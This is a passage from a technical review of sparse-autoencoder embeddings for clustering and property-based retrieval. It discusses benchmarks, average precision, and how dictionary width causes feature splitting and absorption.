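| Instructor | A man's personal journey or crisis | 0.872 | −14.8 |
| Instructor | A group teaming up against a threat | 0.655 | −14.2 |
| Instructor | Soldiers in historical wars | 0.340 | −14.3 |
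| Instructor | Detectives, heists and criminals | 0.850 | −31.4 |
| Instructor | Complicated or unlikely romances | 0.486 | −26.4 |
| SAE, filtered | Heroes against a powerful antagonist | 0.355 | −5.73 |
| SAE, filtered | One person's journey into a new situation | 0.335 | −4.51 |
| SAE, filtered | An event, organisation or period examined | 0.714 | −1.03 |
| SAE, filtered | A group uniting for a common purpose | 0.171 | −0.627 |
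| SAE, filtered | An unlikely pair of characters | 0.403 | −15.2 |

Instructor's clusters again stayed close to genre, with an average accuracy of 0.64. The filtered SAE clusters averaged 0.40. They are mostly about the roles characters play in the plot, which is closer to the request than genre, but the judge often could not match the films to the clusters.

The cluster of films about a group with a common purpose has below-chance accuracy and a z-score close to zero, as a random group would. Its typical film, about Los Angeles residents whose separate lives collide, hardly fits the description. The cluster of films that examine an event, organisation or period is the best candidate for a grouping that dense embeddings miss. Its z-score is also near zero, but the judge recovered 71% of its films. However, its description concerns the films' subjects rather than their characters, so the method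 found a coherent group but not the requested property.

### Fifty clusters at a time

To check that SAE embeddings are reasonable for clustering in general, Jiang and colleagues compared them with dense embeddings on three larger and more varied collections. Two consisted of users' prompts and chatbots' responses from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The third was the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, code, court documents and scientific papers. The SAE and dense clusters were comparably accurate, but accuracy varied more between the SAE clusters.

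With 50 clusters, the paper lists ten examples per method and collection, drawn at random from successive levels of accuracy. Averaging the ten accuracies gives a rough comparison.

| Collection | Dense, average of ten | SAE, average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena prompts | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot Arena responses | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| The Pile | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Guessing would score 0.02, so both methods clearly produce groups that fit their descriptions. In these samples the SAE embedding scores slightly lower on two collections and about the same on the third, which is consistent with the methods being comparable.

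The SAE clusters vary widely in quality. The judge recovered every text in the clusters for zoological species descriptions and for answers that identify capital cities. It recovered none in a cluster of prompts described as simple questions of the form "What is the capital of". Since that description is clear, either the texts didn't fit it or one of the other 49 descriptions fitted them better.

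Another cluster with an accuracy of zero, in the Pile, is described as "Abbreviated or Incomplete User Input", though most documents in the Pile have no user. The wording probably comes from the latent labels, because Goodfire trained the SAE on chatbot conversations. An analyst of legal or scientific texts would have to watch for similar descriptions.

Most SAE clusters in these collections have descriptions similar to those of the dense clusters. The main visible difference in the prompts is that four of the ten SAE examples concern language, such as requests for poems in German and questions in Russian and Polish, while none of the ten dense examples do. Without filtering, an SAE embedding may therefore group texts by subject, language or opening words, depending on the collection.

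### The failure on tweets

Jiang and colleagues also clustered two collections of tweets, one labelled for sentiment and one for emotion. For the SAE embedding, they kept only latents related to sentiment or emotion. Neither the SAE embedding nor the embedding baselines produced clusters that matched the labels. The researchers tried different key phrases and numbers of latents but found no combination that worked well. Models fine-tuned to recognise sentiment or emotion do well on these tasks, so the tweets contain enough information to predict the labels.

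They attribute the failure to how the latents are counted. Jaccard similarity weights every kept latent equally, so if the SAE has many more latents for sadness than for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness instead of sadness from surprise. Developers train dense embedding models to produce similar vectors for texts that people consider similar, but nothing in the training of Llama or the SAE encourages this. The baselines also failed here, so training for similarity is not enough by itself. General-purpose embeddings learn a broad kind of similarity, and emotion is only a small part of it.

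Tweets are short, which probably makes this problem worse. If two tweets each activate five of the kept latents, their Jaccard similarity is 1/9 (0.11) when they share one latent and 2/8 (0.25) when they share two. A single mistaken activation can therefore more than double the similarity, whereas it would make little difference in a long paragraph with dozens of active latents.

The method succeeded on the news paragraphs, which also had sentiment labels. But a language model wrote those paragraphs to express a given sentiment, while people who write tweets may be ironic, or angry and amused at once, and someone else labelled the tweets afterwards. The tweet labels showed that the clusters were wrong. The mathematics solutions and film descriptions have no such labels, so an analyst who tries several phrases and keeps the most convincing clusters cannot independently check whether they match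 the property she had in mind.

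## Retrieving texts by tone, format or reasoning habit

An analyst can use latent labels to search a collection as well as to cluster it. For example, she might want to find every chatbot answer that got stuck repeating itself. A dense embedding search for "repetitive answer" favours texts about repetition, but an answer stuck in a loop may be about any subject, such as French cinema. Jiang and colleagues use the term property-based retrieval for ranking texts by a property they have, whether or not they mention it. They scored the retrieval results against relevance judgements on six collections, so these results are easier to check than their clusters of mathematics solutions and film plots.

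### From descriptions to properties

The task extends earlier work on searching by description. Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023), in *Description-Based Text Similarity*, consider queries such as "substance abuse in animals". Someone who types this wants particular cases, for example a sentence about primates that regularly drink too much alcohol. They define an abstract-description relation between a description D and a text T, which holds when

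- D describes at least some of the content of T, and
- D contains less information than T and is less specific.

Unlike similarity, the relation between a description and a text holds in only one direction. One example is a sentence about a cavalry patrol that rode into Greencastle during the Battle of Gettysburg and captured soldiers carrying letters from Richmond. A valid description is "The disruption of a communication exchange in a rural area", which leaves out the war, the date and the place, whereas a summary would have to keep the main events.

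Ordinary sentence encoders tend to return texts that resemble the description used as the query. For "an architect designing a building", they rank a general remark about how architects work with clients above a sentence naming the designer of Fallingwater, a house in Pennsylvania.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained two new encoders, one for sentences and one for descriptions. GPT-3 wrote five accurate and five misleading descriptions for each of about 166,000 Wikipedia sentences. The main part of the loss compares the vector of a sentence, $v_s$, with those of an accurate description, $v_p$, and a misleading one, $v_n$:

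$$\max\left(0,\;1+\|v_s-v_p\|^2-\|v_s-v_n\|^2\right)$$

If a sentence's squared distance is 0.4 to the correct description and 1.1 to the misleading one, the loss is 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to the misleading description is larger by at least 1. A smaller InfoNCE term, like the one in the medical study, pushes each sentence away from the descriptions of other sentences.

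The test of the encoders used 201 queries over 9.55 million Wikipedia sentences. Crowdworkers saw the new model's top five results mixed with the top five from one of four existing models and marked the ones that fitted the query. On average, 3.89 of the new model's five results fitted, compared with 1.61 to 2.2 for the existing models. In a harder test with misleading sentences mixed in, the new model ranked a correct sentence above the misleading ones for 85% of queries, compared with 74% for the best existing model. The new model still ignores some details. For "The debut novel of a french author", it returned novels by Balzac and Houellebecq whether or not they were debuts.

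These descriptions cover a sentence's content. Jiang and colleagues extend the idea to properties that a text has without stating them, such as tone, layout or a habit of reasoning. They also avoid training a new encoder, because the SAE already has tens of thousands of labelled latents that can serve as descriptions.

### Information that distances barely reflect

A dense embedding may contain information about a property such as tone and still rank texts badly by it. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) tested three embedding models on nine labelled attributes, including topic, emotion, irony and stance on climate. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the embeddings, recovered most of the attributes easily. For subjectivity, they beat always guessing the most common class by up to 42.8 percentage points. But the paper's measure of how closely distances between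 embeddings follow an attribute never exceeded 0.08, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 in an embedding space that the paper had repaired. A search engine that ranks by cosine similarity uses only these distances, so it makes little use of the information the probes can find.

The measure was also low for topic, between 0.02 and 0.08, although dense embeddings visibly group texts by topic. A weak influence on distances may be enough to shape a ranking when every other influence is weaker. The finding therefore does more to explain why cosine search is imprecise than why it favors topic over tone.

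Probes need labelled examples of each attribute, but someone searching for texts by attribute usually has only a sentence describing it. Some attributes also seem to be missing from the embeddings. On one of the three models, probes for offensiveness and hate speech did no better than guessing, so reweighting that model's embeddings would not recover those attributes.

### From a query to a ranking

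Jiang and colleagues begin with the max-pooled latents of every text, keeping the strengths. A search then takes three steps.

1. As in targeted clustering, a dense embedding model finds the latents whose labels are closest to the query. These are the candidates.
2. A language model reads the candidate labels, drops those that have no bearing on the query and ranks the rest. The prompt defines a relevant latent as one likely to appear in a text that fulfils the query.
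3. Each text receives a score, which is a weighted sum of its activations on the chosen latents. A setting called the temperature controls how widely the weight spreads over them.

This method matches the query to the latents' labels, so the reader model never processes the query. In the search systems of Park and colleagues, a query and a passage must share latents, which works because a question and its answer have the same subject. But a sentence that asks for repetitive texts is not itself repetitive, so its latents would mostly concern the subject of repetition.

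The second step is optional. Skipping it avoids a language-model call per query but makes the results slightly worse, because the method then relies entirely on how similar a label's wording is to the query's.

The temperature matters because several latents often share a property. For the query about repetitive answers, the three best latents had almost identical labels. Two were "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop" and "Model is stuck in a repetitive generation loop", and the third also covered incoherent text. The activations and weights below are invented.

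| Text | Output loop | Loop or incoherent text | Generation loop | Score with weights 1, 0, 0 | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Q | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2.8 |

When the temperature is close to zero, all the weight goes to the best latent, and text Q scores zero even though two other latents fire on it strongly. Raising the temperature spreads the weight over more latents and ranks Q first, but raising it too far gives weight to latents that have little to do with the query.

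*InterpEmbed*, the project's software package, has a function that returns the top documents for a single latent, which is the same as putting all the weight on that latent. In the benchmark, a temperature of 0.01 did poorly on all six collections. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* attributes this to noisy labels and to most latents being narrower than any query.

### Six collections and six baselines

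Each collection holds 10,000 texts. For each collection, Jiang and colleagues wrote 30 to 50 queries by hand about properties that someone working with such data might care about.

| Collection | One of the properties |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena prompts | The user poses an ethical dilemma |
| Chatbot Arena responses | The model expresses empathy |
| Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 | The model spots a trap in the problem |
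| The Pile | The text lists changes between software versions |
| Biology abstracts | The study reports a negative result |
| Short stories from Reddit | The tone stays cheerful during dark events |

A language model then read every text and answered 1 or 0 for each query, making 400,000 judgements per collection (10,000 texts × 40 queries). All the texts were shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of the service that ran the model, so the reasoning traces are long only compared with the other collections.

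Some of the queried properties are close to ordinary subjects, such as mentions of human trials in biology abstracts or time travel in stories. Texts with these properties usually contain words that describe them, so dense embeddings and keyword search suit these queries.

The six baselines all rank the full collection.

- The OpenAI baseline embeds the query and the texts with text-embedding-3-large and ranks by cosine similarity.
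- The Gemini baseline does the same with Google's gemini-embedding-001 in its retrieval mode.
- The Qwen baseline uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which accepts instructions. Its instruction is "Given a property query, retrieve texts with that property."
- BM25+LLM asks a language model for ten words or phrases likely to occur in a matching text, then searches for them with BM25.
- OpenAI+LLM asks a language model for up to 20 short phrases that could appear inside a matching text. It searches with the embedding of each phrase and merges the rankings.
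- Gemini+LLM does the same with Gemini embeddings.

Writing phrases that a matching text might contain is called query expansion, and it allows a fairer test of dense embeddings. For a query about empathy, a phrase such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this" is closer to an empathetic answer than a description of empathy is.

### Average precision

The reciprocal rank used for web search rewards a system for finding one good answer quickly. An analyst looking for all the repetitive answers needs a measure that counts every relevant text. Average precision does this. If $R$ is the set of relevant texts and $d_k$ the text in position $k$, it is

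$$AP=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k:\,d_k\in R}\frac{\text{relevant texts in the first } k \text{ positions}}{k}$$

Suppose a collection of six texts has three relevant ones, and a method ranks them first, third and sixth. The precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision is 0.72. Ranking them first, second and third would give 1. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of the average precision over all queries.

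A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of texts that are relevant to the query. If 30% of chatbot responses contain a disclaimer, shuffling them gives about 0.3 for a query that looks for disclaimers. Mean average precision (MAP) can therefore be used to compare methods on the same collection, but not to tell whether search was harder on one collection than on another.

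### The SAE, the best baseline and both together

Jiang and colleagues call OpenAI+LLM the strongest baseline. The table gives MAP for this baseline, the SAE embedding and a combination of the two, with the same temperature (0.2) and number of phrases (18) for all collections.

| Collection | OpenAI+LLM | SAE | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
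| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |
| Average | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.492 |

The SAE leads on responses, reasoning traces and stories, roughly ties on the Pile and biology abstracts, and trails on prompts. Its average lead is small, at 0.022. The combination scores 0.054 higher than the SAE alone.

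The combination uses reciprocal rank fusion, which also merges the rankings for the separate phrases. Fusion ignores the scores, since a cosine similarity and a sum of activations are on different scales, and uses only positions. In its usual form, a text $d$ receives

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\mathrm{rank}_r(d)}$$

where the sum runs over the rankings. A text in third place in one ranking and fourth in the other gets 0.032. A text in first place in one and 200th in the other gets 0.020. Fusion therefore favours texts that both methods rank high, and it works best when the methods make different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compared the order in which each method ranked the relevant texts and found that the SAE differed most from the others.

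On reasoning traces, combining the SAE and OpenAI+LLM rankings scores 0.013 lower than using the SAE alone. The OpenAI+LLM ranking is weakest there, so adding it brings in more errors than new relevant texts. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* suggests that a dense embedding can lose a property that appears only briefly in a long, winding trace because it compresses the whole text, while max-pooling the SAE activations keeps it.

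Many users look only at the first results, so the next table gives the share of relevant texts among the top ten, before and after a language model reordered the top 50.

| Collection | OpenAI+LLM | After reordering | SAE | After reordering | Combined | After reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 0.820 | 0.934 | 0.706 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.920 |
| Responses | 0.722 | 0.904 | 0.764 | 0.884 | 0.842 | 0.934 |
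| Reasoning traces | 0.527 | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.613 | 0.630 | 0.633 |
| The Pile | 0.740 | 0.924 | 0.832 | 0.934 | 0.898 | 0.956 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.817 | 0.910 | 0.773 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.927 |
| Short stories | 0.750 | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.962 |

After reordering, each method does better than the other on three collections. When a language model can reread 50 texts per query, replacing OpenAI+LLM with the SAE improves the top ten results only slightly, except on reasoning traces and stories.

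Reordering the results with a language model barely helped on reasoning traces and slightly hurt the SAE's results. A language model also judged relevance, so reordering should normally bring a ranking closer to those judgements. Either the judgements for traces are unreliable, or ordering 50 traces at once is harder than judging one at a time.

### Queries that gain and queries that lose

Results differ greatly between queries, which the averages don't show. Jiang and colleagues list the SAE's three largest gains and losses against OpenAI+LLM for each collection, with both methods at their best settings for that collection. The table gives the average precision for a selection of these queries.

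| Collection | Property sought | Label of the top latent | OpenAI+LLM | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Mixes languages | User's turn to speak in multi-language conversations | 0.235 | 0.810 |
| Prompts | Contains emojis | Emoji and special Unicode characters used for emotional expression | 0.066 | 0.480 |
| Responses | Stuck in a loop | Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop | 0.129 | 0.532 |
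| Reasoning traces | Pictures the problem | Creating mental images or visualizations in the mind | 0.192 | 0.667 |
| The Pile | Question-and-answer layout | Question-and-answer sequences in dialogue | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Prompts | Asks for fiction | The user is requesting creative generation or writing from the assistant | 0.719 | 0.110 |
| Prompts | Asks for a joke | Discussion or requests for humorous content | 0.860 | 0.443 |
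| Responses | Brief and direct | Instructions requesting brief or concise responses | 0.657 | 0.434 |
| The Pile | Angry language | Aggressive or hostile actions being actively carried out | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Biology abstracts | Data from natural settings | Artificial or controlled environments versus natural/real-world conditions | 0.493 | 0.182 |

The SAE's gains come from properties that aren't tied to particular words. For the loop query, the plain OpenAI embedding's top result was a text about a model's memory becoming corrupted. OpenAI+LLM searched with phrases such as "The sky is blue" repeated several times, and its top results included a text about green grass. The SAE's top three were a French passage that repeats "de la peur", a recipe that repeats the same ingredients, and a list of albums that repeats the same title.

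A text can also either describe a property or exhibit it. For a query about answers that reason in steps, OpenAI+LLM found relevant texts, but they tended to contain the phrase "step by step reasoning". The SAE's results included answers to puzzles about siblings that work through the options without stating a method.

Most of the losses appear to come from latents that almost match the query. The top latent for the fiction query probably also fires on requests for poems, slogans and essays, which count as errors here. Requests for stories often use similar wording, so example phrases find them easily. The top latent for brief responses fires on instructions to be brief, which usually appear in the prompt. The biology latent covers both laboratory and field conditions, so it can rank a laboratory study first for a query about data from the wild. The latent for hostile actions may fire on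 a calm report of a battle.

Simpler methods can achieve some of these gains. A short program could find every prompt containing an emoji, and standard software can detect a change of language. The SAE's advantage is that it handles these queries along with vaguer ones, without anyone writing a program for each.

Both methods did badly on abstracts that report negative results. OpenAI+LLM scored 0.175 and the SAE scored 0.049. The SAE's top latent was for acknowledging limitations or failures, but many abstracts mention a limitation of earlier work before reporting a success.

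### Temperature, judge and training data

Jiang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1.5 and kept the one with the best average MAP on the benchmark itself. They chose the number of phrases for the baselines the same way. This probably inflates the scores only a little, because a single number can't closely fit roughly 200 to 300 queries. Choosing the temperature is a bigger problem for a new user, who has no relevance judgements to tune it with.

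The best temperature also varied, and was higher for the responses and the Pile than for the other four collections. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the SAE learned many good latents for chat, which it was trained on, so more of them can usefully contribute. This explanation fits the responses but not the Pile, which contains little chat, or the prompts, which are chat but did better with a lower temperature.

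They also find that the SAE works best on model-related data similar to its training conversations. The pattern is less clear in MAP, where the SAE's second-largest lead is on Reddit stories and its only clear loss is on chat prompts. Label quality seems to matter separately. When they relabelled all latents using examples from the Pile and from chat conversations, retrieval improved on the collections most like those examples. Wider dictionaries also improved retrieval in smaller reader models.

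The SAE's leads on responses, traces and stories are between 0.045 and 0.076, small enough that each could partly reflect the choice of queries. If the gap between two methods has a standard deviation of 0.25 across queries, its average over 40 queries has a standard error of about 0.04.

The machine judge also makes errors, which matter most for rare properties. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts have a property, and the judge finds all of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the others. It would then mark 199 texts as relevant, about half of them wrongly. A perfect ranking of the true cases would have an average precision of only about 0.53, because the wrongly marked texts would be scattered through the rest of the list. Such errors lower every method's score, and they favour a method that makes the same mistakes as the judge. A person could estimate how common they are by checking a few hundred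 judgements for each collection.

As with the company clusters, no baseline uses the reader model's own activations, so the benchmark can't show how much the SAE itself contributes. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) makes that comparison for matching the symbols of one system to those of another. Its method, SAE-IDF, gives less weight to latents that fire on almost everything. It beat the same model's dense activations on all 12 tasks with Gemma 2 9B and on all but one with Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that a sparse code can be easier to search than the activations it came from, though matching symbols is very different from ranking stories by tone.

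### Harder tests from 2026

*STEB* (2026) scores embeddings on writing style, with tasks such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. DeBERTa-v3-large, a general language model trained to spot words swapped for others, matches dedicated style embeddings on that task without any training on authors. Causal language models such as Llama, which predict the next word, generally do worse than simple methods without a neural network. Comparing a reader model's complete activations is therefore probably a poor way to search by style, which makes the choice of latents more important. *STEB* also finds that even the specialised embeddings have much room for improvement in separating style from content.

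Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) use the term "oblique" for queries about properties that have little or no expression on the surface of the text. Their benchmark, *OBLIQ-Bench*, has five tasks.

| Task | What makes a text relevant | Queries | Texts | Relevant texts per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter-Conflict | Implies a stance without stating it | 281 | 72,122 | 9.8 |
| WildChat Errors | Shows a particular chatbot failure | 40 | 507,729 | 18.9 |
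| Math Meta-Program | Is solved by the same technique | 151 | 3,508 | 13.5 |
| Writing-Style | Has the same author but another topic | 512 | 10,389 | 9.0 |
| Congress Hearings | Matches a vague memory of an exchange | 254 | 213,650 | 1 |

For most of the tasks, a person defines the property. A language model then records its value for every text, groups texts with nearly the same value and writes a query for each group without reusing the texts' wording. In the Twitter task, tweets that openly state a stance stay in the collection but never count as relevant, so a method gains nothing by finding texts that mention the property. For many queries in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, however, a text that merely mentions the property can count as relevant.

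Tchuindjo and colleagues tested systems including keyword search, dense embeddings and language-model agents that search in several steps. All of them scored poorly, often close to zero on nDCG@10. GPT-5.2 scored far better when the researchers added the missing relevant texts to a pool of difficult candidates and had it rank the pool. They define a task's retrieval–verification gap as the best score from a powerful model used this way minus the best score from an efficient search system. On a set of competition mathematics problems from BRIGHT, an older benchmark, the dense model Gemini-Embedding-2 scores 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scores 0.84, so the gap is 0.64.

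The comparison did not include SAE embeddings, which address the same bottleneck because they can be used to rank the whole collection before any language model rereads it. The chatbot task is the closest to Jiang and colleagues' benchmark but much harder, since only about one conversation in 27,000 is relevant to a given query. At that rate, a latent that wrongly fires on 1% of conversations would mix 19 relevant conversations with some 5,000 irrelevant ones, unless it fired much more strongly on the relevant ones.

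Some chatbot failures, such as endless repetition, have their own latent. Others depend on how distant parts of a conversation relate. Tchuindjo and colleagues describe a chatbot that receives a formatting rule, breaks it several turns later and never corrects itself. A max-pooled embedding could record that the user gave a rule and that the answers contain bullet points, but it discards the order of events. Unless the reader model detects the breach as it reads and the SAE has a latent for it, this conversation may have the same embedding as one in which the chatbot followed the rule.

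## How dictionary width decides how fine the clusters are

Dictionary width largely determines whether an SAE has a latent for a property, and whether that property takes up one latent or twenty. Width therefore limits how fine a distinction clustering can make and changes which texts count as similar.

### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term feature splitting after training SAEs of different widths on the same small language model. Their clearest example is base64, which encodes computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has one base64 latent, which seems to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

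One of the three latents fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third followed no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings that activate it most strongly and found ordinary text. The strongest examples for the other two did not decode to ordinary text. Together, the three seem to cover the same tokens as the single latent in the narrow dictionary.

This would affect clustering. Most base64 strings contain both alphabetic characters and digits, so after max-pooling, a document with an encoded letter would probably activate all three latents and a document with an encoded photograph only two. The Jaccard similarity of the two documents on these latents is then 2/3, compared with 1 for the narrow dictionary.

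Latents can also split by subject. In the narrowest dictionary, one latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has separate latents for "the" in machine learning, abstract algebra and gravitation, where the next word may be "dataset", "subgroup" or "spacetime", respectively.

To trace such splits, Bricken and colleagues compared pairs of latents from different dictionaries. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations twice, once on the tokens where the first latent fires and once on the tokens where the second fires, and kept the larger value. Keeping the larger value matters because a narrow latent fires on only a small share of a broad latent's tokens, so the similarity measured on those tokens is low. They linked pairs that scored above about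 0.4. The links do not form a tree, because latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) argues that an SAE has to be very large to recover all the concepts a language model learns, because there are so many. Anthropic later trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Assuming that the model's activation vectors are as long as GPT-3's, a LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimates that the largest SAE has more than 2,800 latents for each number in the vector, compared with 8 in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. One reader's *Literature Review* of the project gives the neighbourhoods of San Francisco as an example of a concept that splits as the dictionary grows. It says that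 a concept's frequency in the training data strongly predicts whether it gets its own latent, so rare concepts tend to appear only in wide dictionaries.

Not every new latent comes from splitting. O'Neill and colleagues found latents in their larger SAEs that share little meaning with the closest latent in a smaller one, which suggests that the smaller dictionaries missed some of the content in the abstracts.

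Splitting is not always a problem, either. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE on Gemma 2 2B had one latent for tokens that begin with a small "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and it may be more useful to keep them separate or to merge them, depending on the task. To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the letter from its $k$ most useful latents. If the classifier improves sharply when $k$ rises from 1 to 2, as it does for "L", the property has probably split in two. An analyst with some labelled texts could use the same test to count the latents a property takes up.

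### How splitting changes similarity

Suppose an analyst keeps only the latents for tone and compares three apologies. A cook apologises for recommending the wrong knife. A shop apologises for sending the wrong parcel and adds that it regrets any inconvenience. A chatbot apologises for declining a request and adds the same stock phrase. In a narrow dictionary, all three messages activate one "apologetic" latent. In a wider one, that latent splits into separate latents for admitting an error, refusing and stock service phrases.

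| Message | Narrow dictionary | Wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cook | apologetic | error |
| Shop | apologetic | error, service phrase |
| Chatbot | apologetic | refusal, service phrase |

The shop and the chatbot share one of the three latents that occur in either message, so their similarity drops from 1 to 1/3.

| Pair | Similarity, narrow | Similarity, wider |
|---|---|---|
| Shop and chatbot | 1 | 1/3 |
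| Cook and shop | 1 | 1/2 |
| Cook and chatbot | 1 | 0 |

A cheerful message with only a "cheerful" latent has a similarity of 0 to all three apologies in either dictionary. In the wider dictionary, the cook's apology is therefore as different from the chatbot's as from the cheerful message. Jaccard similarity depends only on whether two texts have the same latents, not on how close in meaning different latents are.

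With the narrow dictionary, the apologies have identical embeddings, so asking for more clusters cannot divide them meaningfully. With the wider one, a further cluster can separate the refusal from the two admissions of error, which may be what someone studying chatbots wants. An analyst who wants all the apologies together depends on messages such as the shop's, which have something in common with both of the others. If the collection contained only the cook's message, the chatbot's and the cheerful one, no pair would share a latent, and any division into two clusters would be arbitrary.

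### Properties with many latents

A wide dictionary splits concepts that are common or varied in the SAE's training data into more latents than other concepts, and binarising gives every latent the same weight. Jiang and colleagues blame this kind of imbalance for the failed clustering of tweets by emotion.

Suppose a dictionary has six latents for sadness and one for surprise. Text X reports a sudden death and activates four of the sadness latents and the surprise latent. Text Y activates the same four sadness latents, and text Z activates only the surprise latent. X has a Jaccard similarity of 4/5 to Y and 1/5 to Z, so it is clustered with the sad texts. If each emotion had one latent, X would have a similarity of 1/2 to both. The extra latents also separate sad texts from each other, because a text that activates only the grief latents has a similarity of 0 to one that activates only the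 loneliness latents.

The imbalance can be large. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* reports that 537 latents in Goodfire's SAE, nearly 1% of those with labels, are labelled "Offensive request from the user". If two messages activate the same 20 of these latents and one message also activates a latent for politeness, their similarity is still 20/21, or 0.95. The 537 latents probably respond to different kinds of request that the labels don't distinguish, and some fire on texts that are not offensive. Relabelling them by comparing texts that activate them with texts that don't could reveal the differences, but it would not change the number of latents or their combined weight.

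### Gaps in a general latent

Chanin and colleagues show that even if a general latent remains after splitting, it often stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. They call this feature absorption. An analyst who filters on "apologetic" and ignores its variants can therefore miss relevant texts.

This happens because SAE training favours few active latents. Suppose the reader model represents apology and refusal by orthogonal unit vectors $p$ and $c$, and every refusal in the training data contains an apology. The activation vector on a token from a refusal is then $p+c$, which an SAE can reconstruct exactly in two ways.

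| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the refusal latent | $c$ | $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations on a refusal | apologetic 1, refusal 1 | refusal 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on a refusal | 2$\alpha$ | 1.41$\alpha$ |
| Does "apologetic" fire on refusals? | Yes | No |

The refusal latent now contains the apology, so the apologetic latent can stay off on refusals without any loss of accuracy. It still fires on apologies that are not refusals. Training a TopK SAE also favors absorption, because it frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

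Chanin and colleagues tested this with four invented features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent learned one feature perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of cases, occur only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the direction of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents did not change. At these rates, this absorption cuts the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25.

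*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general condition. Dictionary learning keeps features stable when switching one off does not change the range of values the others can take. Independent features meet this condition, but a general property and its special case do not. For example, a text without any apology cannot contain an apologetic refusal, so switching off the first feature also switches off the second.

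The effect also occurs in real SAEs. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on tokens that begin with "s" but not on the token "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 fires there instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" information. Chanin and colleagues found that setting latent 1085 to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than zeroing any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, zeroing it had no significant effect.

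They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested and concluded that choosing a different width or sparsity does not solve it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 across a range of dictionaries, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. It also notes that the experiment on "short" establishes absorption for only one latent in one dictionary. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known. Nobody has an equally clear list of apologetic tokens, so the absorption rate for tone could be higher or lower.

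In targeted clustering, a filter can look complete but miss relevant latents. An analyst might search the labels for "apologetic" and keep a latent whose label fits. If the refusal latent has absorbed the apology but its label mentions only declined requests, the filter may drop it, and apologetic refusals end up among the texts without an apology. In the worst case, a text has none of the kept latents. The Jaccard similarity of two such texts is 0 divided by 0, so the program has to assign a value by convention. Adding "refusal" to the key phrases solves the problem, but the analyst has to think of it.

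Max-pooling makes absorption less harmful. Chanin and colleagues examined single tokens, but a latent appears in a max-pooled text embedding if it fires on even one token. A long message loses the apologetic latent only if more specific latents have replaced it on every apologetic token. Tweets and one-line answers have fewer tokens, so absorption is more likely to remove a latent from their embeddings.

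### Tests with narrower and wider dictionaries

Jiang and colleagues repeated their main tests with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. They took the labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that documents latents. Most comparisons use the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

| Task | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
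|---|---|---|
| Finding known differences between collections | Weaker | Better, but notably worse than the Llama SAE |
| Finding planted correlations | None found | Some found, with much noise |
| Clustering the news paragraphs by a chosen property | Works, with quality depending on the property | Works, with quality depending on the property |
| Property-based retrieval | Weaker | Better |

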